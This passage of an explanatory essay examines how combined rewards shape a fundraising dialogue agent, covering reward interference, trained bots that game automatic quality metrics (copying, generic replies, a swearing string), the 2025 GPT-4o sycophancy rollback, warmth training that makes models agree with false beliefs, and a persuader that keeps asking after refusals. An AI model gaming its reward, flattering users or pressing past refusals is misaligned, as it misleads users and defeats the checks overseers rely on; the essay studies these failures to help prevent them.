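One of these terms is the attribute's covariance with itself, which is 1 after standardising, so its own weight counts in full. The other terms depend on how the attribute covaries with the other attributes in the score.

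Take three standardised attributes of a fundraising agent: success S, politeness P and pressure Q. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Success has a correlation of 0.3 with politeness and 0.2 with pressure, and politeness and pressure have a correlation of −0.1. Covariance weights are the correlations with success, so the score is S + 0.3P + 0.2Q. The covariances with the score are

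politeness: 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.58

pressure: 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.37

Both are positive, so training makes the agent more polite and also pushier. A designer who tracked only politeness and donations would see both improve.

Pressure still rises when it is taken out of the score, because it helps with success. Its covariance with the score is then 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17. Pressure falls only if its weight is below −0.17.

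| Weight on pressure | Covariance of success | Covariance of politeness | Covariance of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (covariance weight) | 1.13 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| −0.1 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| −0.3 | 1.03 | 0.63 | −0.13 |

A penalty weight of −0.1 slows the rise in pressure but does not stop it. The weight that does reduce pressure lowers the covariance of success only slightly here, from 1.13 to 1.03.

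A good attribute can also fall even when its weight is positive. Suppose respect has a correlation of only 0.05 with success, pressure has a correlation of 0.4 with success, and respect and pressure have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. With covariance weights, the covariance of respect with the score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10, so the agent becomes less respectful as it trains on the score. To prevent this, the designer would have to give respect a weight above 0.15, three times its covariance weight.

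These calculations assume that the agent's replies show the same correlations as the recorded dialogues. The correlations may differ from the start, or they can change during training, so a designer would have to keep measuring the covariances on new replies. This takes little extra work, because training already requires scoring the replies.

### Nineteen runs out of thirty

Lu and Jiang compared nine methods of combining objectives, including the plain weighted sum, a self-adjusting multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF, and several methods that combine the training updates instead of the rewards. They used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six data sets covering mathematics, instructions, programming, summaries and safety.

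The main test used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three yes-or-no rewards. Accuracy requires the correct answer. Clarity requires visible steps, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then", and an answer in a marked box. A reply earns the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average reply so far in training.

They ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models, for a total of 30 runs. A run showed interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective kept improving. This happened in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy fell every time. Eighteen of the 19 were on two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

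To check that the combination was to blame, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each reward alone.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 2% | 3% | 989 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 89% | 505 |
| Clarity | 13% | 95% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 36% | 99% | 113 |

When the model was trained on accuracy alone, its accuracy still fell about 6 percentage points from its peak late in training. Training on all three objectives lowered it by 14 points, so most of that loss came from the combination. Conciseness was probably the main cause, because shorter replies lower the average length that later replies have to beat. A model that has cut its replies to 113 tokens (words or parts of words) has little room left to work out a problem.

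Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell in two larger models, from 74% to 51% for Ministral-8B and from 50% to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31% to 80%, while its replies became shorter. A score that is harmless for one model can therefore harm another, so a designer who switches to a new model has to test the score again.

The results for other tasks are similar. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and left out nearly everything.

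None of these objectives measures politeness or respect. The closest is the "helpfulness" reward for IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements. This reward ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the share of requirements that the model met rose by 0.19. But the reward depends only on word count and stops growing at 150 words, so its fall means that replies got shorter. The fall is also barely larger than the 0.03 variation between runs.

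In an appendix, Lu and Jiang report a safety result that is more relevant to respect than the helpfulness figure. They trained a model on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about harmful requests, with rewards for harmlessness, length up to 120 words, and conciseness. A toxicity classifier supplied the harmlessness reward, which averaged 0.999 both before and after training. Lu and Jiang explain that the classifier reacts to toxic language, so a politely worded answer to a dangerous request passes. A measure that gives nearly every reply the same value can neither steer training nor reveal a decline, so the 0.999 average does not prove that the model stayed safe.

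### Where the law failed, and what reweighting repaired

The law predicted the IFEval result well. The covariance of helpfulness with the score was close to zero on average and negative for 42% of the training prompts, far more often than for the other objectives. But the law did not predict the three largest declines, which were in accuracy on MATH-500, the pass rate of programs and the coverage of summaries. The covariance was almost never negative for accuracy, which fell from 50% to 36%. It was never negative to three decimal places for the pass rate, and it was negative for only 2% of prompts for coverage.

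Lu and Jiang correctly explain that the law describes a single step and can't predict where a long series of steps will end. This doesn't fully explain the failed predictions, since steps that each raise accuracy should add up to a rise. A more likely reason is that real training steps differ from the ideal step in the proof. They have a noticeable size and rely on a few sampled replies, and a change made for one prompt also alters the replies to others. A negative covariance is therefore a useful warning that respect may fall, but a positive one doesn't guarantee that it won't.

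Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, uses the covariance to adjust the weights during training. After each step, it updates a running average of each objective's covariance with the training signal. If the average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight. While every average stays above its target, the method is an ordinary weighted sum.

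| | Loss from peak, equal weights | Loss from peak, COVER | Conciseness, equal weights | Conciseness, COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 0.149 | 0.101 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 0.141 | 0.090 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

COVER thus prevented about a third of the loss that the weighted sum had caused, but it reduced conciseness. The figures for MATH-500 come from the highest target tested, at which the weight on accuracy grew from 33% to 74% of the total. Low targets made no difference, but on a 7-billion-parameter model only the lowest of the four targets reliably helped, so the right setting has to be found by trial and error. COVER did not help the summaries, which lost almost half their coverage in the first ten steps, before the weight could grow.

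On the safety data set, COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, taking it from 0.33 to 2.25, because the covariance was always near zero. The higher weight had no effect because the classifier scored the replies the same, which left training no difference to act on.

### When a higher reward means a worse reply

Interference lowers an attribute's measured value, so a designer who watches every attribute can see it. It is harder to notice when the agent has learned to exploit a proxy, because the measured value rises while the quality it stands for gets worse.

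Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the point where this starts. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards that compare the model's reply with the one a person wrote. One reward measures the overlap in words and phrasing, and the other measures whether both replies have the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged the results by averaging several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety.

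When Moskovitz and colleagues used either reward alone, the evaluation score first rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They call the turning point the "proxy point". They then fitted a surface showing the evaluation score for every combination of the two rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points. They conclude that the correlation between the rewards shifts the point past which more reward lowers the evaluation score.

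The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from one pair of rewards and one collection of conversations, no people judged the replies, and the highest point is on a fitted surface rather than a result from any trained model. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for the acceptability score, which gives the largest weights to the attributes most strongly correlated with success. Cheerfulness, for example, may help up to a point and then sound false. Training on donations already makes the agent more cheerful, so it would reach that point sooner, and the sentiment term in the score would push it further.

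Stopping training early only partly solves the problem, because each reward may become harmful at a different time. Moskovitz and colleagues instead use constraints to hold each reward at its own proxy point, the value beyond which raising it further does harm. The designer first has to find those points, which requires a trustworthy evaluation separate from the score.

### A perfect score for a poor reply

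Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, deliberately exploited proxies for reply quality. They tested six automatic measures, most of them trained models whose scores correlate well with human ratings. Each measure served as the only reward for training BlenderBot on three collections of conversations. They trained each version ten times and kept the run with the highest reward.

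The trained bots usually ended up using one of three tricks. Some copied the other speaker's words, sometimes changing "you" to "I". Others gave the same reply to everything, and a few filled a fixed template with words from the conversation.

| Measure and conversations | The bot's reply to every message | Its score | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, everyday talk | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
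| BlenderBot's language model, emotional talk | "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" | 0.333 | 0.264 |
| ATT, small talk between strangers | A string of swear words and exclamation marks | 0.813 | 0.002 |

MAUDE gave a question about a car almost the maximum score even when nobody had mentioned a car. The second reply is very polite, but it is so generic that the bot would also give it to someone who had just got engaged.

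The swearing reply shows that a measure can seem reliable on ordinary text and fail completely on text that only training would produce. Nobody would have thought to test ATT on that string. The penalty Jaques and colleagues used for departing from normal language would discourage the swearing reply, but would have much less effect on the two polite ones.

Combining measures helped only a little. USR Full, one of the six measures, combines two of the others, and the trained bots beat human replies on it in only one of the three collections, by 7.54 to 7.51. But when Deriu and colleagues copied the conversation back as the reply, the copy scored 9.43 on USR Full in the collection of everyday talk, compared with 7.90 for human replies. Both of its components overrated copying, so the combination did too. An acceptability score with several indicators of respect would be more robust only if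 the indicators make different mistakes.

These measures are from 2021 and earlier. A current language model used as a judge would surely detect a bot that answers everything with a question about a car, but it may still have subtler biases that training can exploit. The experiment is still a useful routine check. Before adding an indicator to a score, a designer can train an agent on that indicator alone and read its replies.

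### The sycophancy rollback of 2025

The best-known failure of a combined reward in a product came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

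By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

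Changes that are harmless one at a time can together lower one part of a combined score even as the total rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on users' votes.

| Training setup | Flattering reply's lead in the combined reward |
|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.30 |
| Votes get 30% of the weight | 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.06 |
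| The same, and another change raises the lead in votes to 0.8 | 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.8 = +0.03 |

The votes alone would have left frank replies ahead, and the other change alone would have had no effect on the reward. Together they give flattering replies a tiny lead, so by the covariance law each further training step produces more flattery. In the two-reply example, any positive lead is enough for flattery to win eventually.

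OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no weights, so outsiders can't check which change mattered most. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post about the rollback, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, because a user who votes seconds after reading a reply can't yet know whether the advice will turn out well.

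OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem, as none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they shared a bias with the new reward signal.

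Indicators of sentiment, politeness and hate speech would probably not have helped, because a flattering reply is positive, polite and free of slurs. A covariance weight on user approval could even have made the problem worse. Researchers have since found related problems when training models to be warmer.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also said it would treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release even if user tests look good. This adds a minimum standard outside the reward, so user approval can't make up for failing it.

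### Standardising each reward separately

Much of the technical work in 2026 concerns the narrower problem of adding rewards together without one dominating the others. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of replies to each prompt. It then adds up each reply's rewards and standardises the totals within the group to get each reply's "advantage". Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

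*GDPO* (2026) reverses the order by standardising each reward within the group before adding the results. It then rescales the sums over the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. The example below uses an invented group of four replies and omits the final rescaling.

| Donation | Respect | Add, then standardise (GRPO) | Standardise, then add (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
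| $2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| $2 | 0.7 | 1.09 | 2 |
| $0 | 0.5 | −1.09 | −2 |
| $0 | 0.7 | −0.90 | 0 |

Donations vary ten times as much as respect, so they almost completely determine the advantages under GRPO. As a result, GRPO reinforces the less respectful of the two successful replies nearly as much as the more respectful one, while GDPO doesn't reinforce it at all.

Adding rewards before standardising them can also turn noise into a strong signal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that when two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their totals hardly differ, and dividing by that small spread inflates the remaining differences. If one reply earns 1 for success and 0 for respect, and another earns 0 and 1.01, the totals are 1 and 1.01. Standardising turns them into −1 and 1, as if the second reply were far better.

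Several teams have tested the method, mostly outside dialogue. *GDPO*, the developers' own paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports better results than GRPO on both correctness and format when a model learns to call software tools. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small model with two rewards and changed only whether the rewards were standardised before or after they were added. Near the end of training, the model whose rewards were standardised first solved 67.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the other solved 46.5%. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator. Training on people's preferences alone made its images less faithful to the request, and training on faithfulness alone made them less appealing. GDPO with both rewards improved faithfulness and appeal.

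GDPO doesn't always help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this kind of training, describes four attempts to use it on a reward with five parts, including an answer's correctness and cost. The report concludes that GDPO was the wrong method for that setting.

GDPO has a drawback for safety because standardising scores within a group removes all information about how serious a fault is. Suppose three of four replies have a respect score of 0.9 and the fourth contains a slur and scores 0. The fourth reply's standardised score is −1.73. It would also be −1.73 if the reply were only a little curt and scored 0.85, so training discourages the curt remark as strongly as the slur. If all four replies contain a slur and score 0, none is penalised for it. Designers who use GDPO should therefore remove or separately penalise replies that fall below a fixed standard.

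GDPO still adds the rewards together at the end, so they can cancel each other. In the table above, a successful but less respectful reply and an unsuccessful but more respectful one both get exactly 0, so the model learns nothing from either. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such replies as noise. One version of the method drops every reply that is above average on one reward and below average on another. A milder version drops a reply only if most of its signal cancels out. Prompts with few remaining replies then have less influence on training.

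Dropping these replies may speed up learning, but it can also discard evidence that a reply is disrespectful. Suppose a reply scores slightly above average on success, at 0.5, and far below average on respect, at −2. GDPO would add these scores to get −1.5 and make the reply less likely. The stricter version of GD²PO drops the reply because the signs differ. The milder version keeps it if the threshold is low enough, since 1.5 of the 2.5 points of signal remain after the scores are added.

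Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, calculate a separate training update for each reward, then combine the updates rather than the rewards. Their method limits how far the larger update dominates when two agree, and removes the part of each that works against the other when they conflict. They compared this with the earlier methods by training a 4-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. The scores are averages over three sets of prompts, and higher is better.

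| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Of the GDPO tests described here, this one comes closest to combining a goal with safety. Standardising the rewards separately raised harmlessness by 0.02, less than the variation between training runs. ORPG did clearly better on both measures. So GDPO's large gains in mathematics and image generation may not carry over to safety, at least when the two rewards already have similar scales.

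Fang and colleagues also describe a one-sided rule for cases in which one objective matters more. The rule leaves the primary objective's update unchanged and removes only the part of the other update that opposes it. For example, if safety is the primary objective, each update can be written as a pair of numbers, with movement towards safety first and movement in an unrelated direction second. If the safety update is (1, 0) and the success update is (−1, 2), their sum is (0, 2), and safety doesn't improve. The rule changes the success update to (0, 2), so the total is (1, 2) and safety improves as much as it would have alone.

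A designer could use this rule to put respect ahead of donations without choosing a weight. Fang and colleagues applied it only to mathematics, where correctness took priority over short answers. They gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal priority.

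## Polite persuasion and the choice of the primary goal

Every way of combining a goal with respect takes the goal as given. Sanders and colleagues therefore add the condition that the agent's goal should be "generally accepted as beneficial" and that achieving it should not intentionally lead the user or anyone else to harm. Raising money for a children's charity easily meets this condition. In this scheme, the primary attribute determines what the agent is trying to do, while secondary attributes such as sentiment affect only how it pursues that goal.

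### The same agent, two causes

Suppose a developer builds a courteous agent that raises money for Save the Children. Someone copies it, replaces the charity's name with an invented one and keeps the money. The copy makes the same appeals, thanks people in the same words and collects the same amounts. Every attribute has the same value in both campaigns, so the acceptability scores are identical.

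In the fraud, the agent's courtesy also makes the harm worse. If warmth helps to raise money, a warm agent cheats more people than a rude one, which would put some of them off. In the self-play test, planning with the score brought nine more pledges per hundred conversations. If real people reacted like the simulated ones, a fraudster who used this method would gain nine more victims per hundred.

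Hardly any measure of a conversation could distinguish the two campaigns, so it makes sense to put the condition outside the score. But the condition is supposed to restrain the same person who chooses the primary attribute, and a fraudster will ignore it. Honest developers face a different problem, because many goals are neither as widely approved as feeding children nor as widely condemned as theft. An insurance policy can suit one customer and waste another's money, and a political campaign always has opponents.

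The condition also applies to the cause in general, but the harm may fall on one person. Giving a dollar to hungry children is a good use of money unless the donor needed it for dinner. An agent that takes the dollar without noticing that need intends no harm, so it still meets the condition.

### Fifty cents after three refusals

In the dialogue where a persuadee says "No thank you" three times and then gives 50 cents, the cause is a good one. The persuader makes eight appeals in a row. After the first refusal, the persuader politely asks for the reason. The persuadee says that they already help many children and have given 15 years of their life to charity. The persuader answers, "I'm not asking you to donate years of your life", and suggests a couple of cents, then 25. The persuadee objects that small change won't help children who need to get out of a war zone. In the eighth appeal, the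 persuader acknowledges that the persuadee may still not want to give. The persuadee offers the 50 cents only after this, saying, "If it makes you happy". The persuader thanks them warmly and calls them a "blessed soul".

Most of these lines are polite if read one at a time. The persuader says "please" and "I'd really appreciate it" and never insults anyone. The donation counts as a success, and annotators saw progress towards it, although the progression function's estimate stayed negative.

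That estimate is a point in favour of the score. The model had apparently learned to associate repeated refusals with a poor outcome, so an agent that planned with it would try to avoid conversations like this one. But it probably learned this because people who refuse usually give nothing. If the training data had included many people who eventually gave in, the model could have learned to associate refusals with later gifts. A low estimate also doesn't make the agent stop, because the agent sends the best candidate even when all the estimates are negative.

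The exact score rewards persistence. Suppose donations average 35 cents with a standard deviation of 50 cents (the second figure is invented). No donation then scores −0.7 and a 50-cent donation scores +0.3, a difference of 1.0. With the earlier weight of 0.3 on the persuadee's sentiment, that sentiment would have to fall by more than 3.3 standard deviations to cancel the gain. If one more appeal lowers sentiment by 0.1 standard deviations, it lowers the score by 0.03, so the appeal raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 3% chance of producing the 50 cents.

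The persuadee never says they have come to believe that 50 cents would help, and pleasing the persuader is a poor reason to donate. They may still have changed their mind, since persuadees entered their donations privately and this one could have entered nothing. The gift was presumably real, because the filtered data left out broken promises.

### Courtesy and persuasive power

A fundraiser would have a reason to drop politeness if it made an agent less persuasive. The studies of human persuaders gave mixed results. Support and empathy were associated with donations in Persuasion For Good, but most forms of politeness made little difference to whether requests for free pizza succeeded.

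In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI fundraiser with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. All participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

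| Conversation partner | Participants | Average increase in donation over control |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6 pence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pence |

The AI's increase over the control group was more than three times the canvassers', though an earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times. This doesn't mean that the AI raised three times as much money in total. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more.

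Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. But they also gave it higher ratings for commitment escalation, the technique of moving from small agreements to larger ones, which is closer to pressure than to courtesy. The AI scored higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced gave higher ratings throughout. The ratings show that a fundraiser can be far more effective without seeming colder. Because the experiment didn't vary tone separately from content, it can't establish whether the AI's warmth helped it raise money.

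The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest that warmth was not the main cause of the AI's advantage in persuasion there. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for champion debaters. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

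Getting people to act may work differently from changing their opinions. Earlier research by members of the team found that conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. Any effect on giving also seems short-lived. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

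### Training a model to be warm

Warmth can also change what an agent tells people. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 conversations with people to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions with known answers. A revised version of the paper appeared in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

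| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |
| Overall, plain questions | 7.4 points |
| Overall, user also expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| Overall, user also states a false belief | 11.0 points |

These figures are in percentage points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The larger figures presumably come from particular models and from questions with added emotions or false beliefs.

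In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The warm model says it is sorry to hear that and agrees with the claim, while the original model politely corrects the mistake. In another, from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the warm model tells a user that declassified documents support the idea that Hitler escaped to Argentina.

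A designer who tracked only sentiment, refusals and standard test scores would have missed this problem and concluded that the training had worked. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether retraining in any style would have caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates changed by anywhere from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so they concluded that warmth was probably responsible. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

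Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this comparison doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the original replies. They tested this with three models and a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. On the questions about common misconceptions, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether it trained on the original replies or on warm ones. The other two models lost slightly more accuracy with the original replies than with the warm ones. The researchers argue that the drop comes from training on long, varied conversations and then testing on short factual questions.

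This is a serious objection, but their other results suggest that warmth itself also lowers accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, without further training, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Unsuitable training data can't explain that drop.

They also built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely. One version was warm throughout, while the other was direct about mathematics, firm about false beliefs, professional about medicine and warm only when the user needed emotional support. The table shows the results on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

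| Model | Honesty before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Constant warmth made all three models less honest, and fitting the tone to the subject was better in every case. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The two teams' findings are compatible if warmth itself does some damage and unsuitable training data does more. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect.

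The acceptability score rewards constant warmth because it gives sentiment the same weight whether the user wants sympathy after a bereavement or the correct dose of a medicine.

### When politeness harms the user

The warm models were least reliable with sad users, who may have most needed accurate advice. A soothing falsehood improves the user's mood during the conversation, when a sentiment indicator measures it, but the damage may come weeks later.

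Validating advice can also harm people other than the user. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. The same researchers found that language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

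One reasonable test is whether the person would still welcome the polite reply if they knew the relevant facts and why the agent chose those words. A gentle correction passes this test, but agreeing that the Earth is flat fails it, as does a compliment meant to make refusing awkward. In the 50-cent dialogue, asking once for a reason probably passes, but relying on the persuadee's reluctance to be rude does not.

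Making the agent blunt would cause a different problem, because users sometimes deserve validation. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models. But it also made them withhold validation that was due, and 51% of these new failures were graded 3 or 4 in severity, the two highest grades tested for. Even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth increased such failures in two of the four models that received it.

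### Can the score carry the remedies?

Several safeguards would address these problems more directly than a sentiment term. An agent could disclose that it is a machine, get consent before it tries to persuade anyone, stop when a person refuses, and tell the truth. Each could be scored as another secondary attribute, but most work better as rules.

A score fitted to Persuasion For Good would give no weight to an agent's disclosure that it is a machine, because both speakers in those conversations were people. If new data showed that people gave less to a machine that identified itself, the weight would be negative and the score would penalise disclosure. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though their own experiments didn't test this. If that holds for fundraising, the agent could disclose in a fixed opening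 sentence, which would lose the charity little money and wouldn't need to be scored.

Consent has to come before the conversation that the score evaluates. People who agree to hear an appeal probably give more than people who don't, so consent might well get a positive weight. But in a weighted sum, a large enough donation would still make up for not having asked. What people have agreed to also matters. Persuadees in Persuasion For Good knew the conversation would be about a charity, which isn't the same as agreeing to eight appeals. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could end the conversation after the second turn. An agent can give people that option every time and remind them of it.

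To honour a refusal, an agent must recognise and remember it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, built a donation agent that does both. If a user declines its request for a donation, the agent records the refusal and discards candidate replies that contradict it, such as "Thanks for your donation". The record was meant to keep the agent consistent, and the agent could still go on trying to persuade the user. But a designer could use the same record to block further requests. The classifier that recognised what users were doing had an F1 of only 0.62, so it would have made many mistakes, though a current language model should do better.

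Putting refusals into the score is less reliable. Suppose dialogues in which the persuader asks again after a refusal raise 10 cents on average and all others raise 45 cents. A yes-or-no indicator for asking again, with a covariance weight, would then carry a penalty of 35 cents. If the persuader asks again and gets 50 cents, the dialogue still scores 15 cents higher than one that ended at the refusal, leaving sentiment aside. The indicator also applies its penalty only once, so a third or fourth request adds nothing to it. Counting the requests would fix that, but an agent would still keep asking if its chance of a large gift were good enough.

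A rule can stop this and still allow some second attempts. In the other dialogue that Sanders and colleagues print, the persuadee worries that charities spend too much on overheads. An agent could fairly answer that concern once, but it should then accept the next refusal, thank the person and stop asking. Some people who would eventually have given gladly will give nothing, and the charity has to accept that loss.

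Truthfulness is the best candidate for an attribute, because researchers can measure it at least roughly. Hackenburg and colleagues automatically extracted the factual claims from each message and checked them with web searches. In their experiments on political opinions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also hardly noticed inaccuracy, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied. If the same is true of donations, accuracy would get a covariance weight close to zero, and the number of claims could get a large positive one. An agent would then score higher for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

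An average score for truthfulness would hide serious lies, even if a designer set its weight by hand. The AI in the opinion experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so one lie would still leave 97% of them accurate. It's better to check each claim before sending it and block the ones that fail. A single indicator also won't catch every kind of dishonesty. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared models with different personas when users repeatedly challenged their answers. An objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct and a strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. But how readily a persona abandoned factual answers didn't reliably predict how much it praised users' work, so a designer would have to test for flattery separately.

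Truthfulness is also the only one of these safeguards that could expose the fraudulent fundraiser, whose appeals depend on a lie about where the money goes. But the checker would need information about who controls the bank account, which isn't in the conversation. The fraudster also runs the agent and could remove the checker. Protection against a bad goal therefore has to come from someone the fraudster doesn't control, such as the company that supplies the language model or the one that processes the payments.
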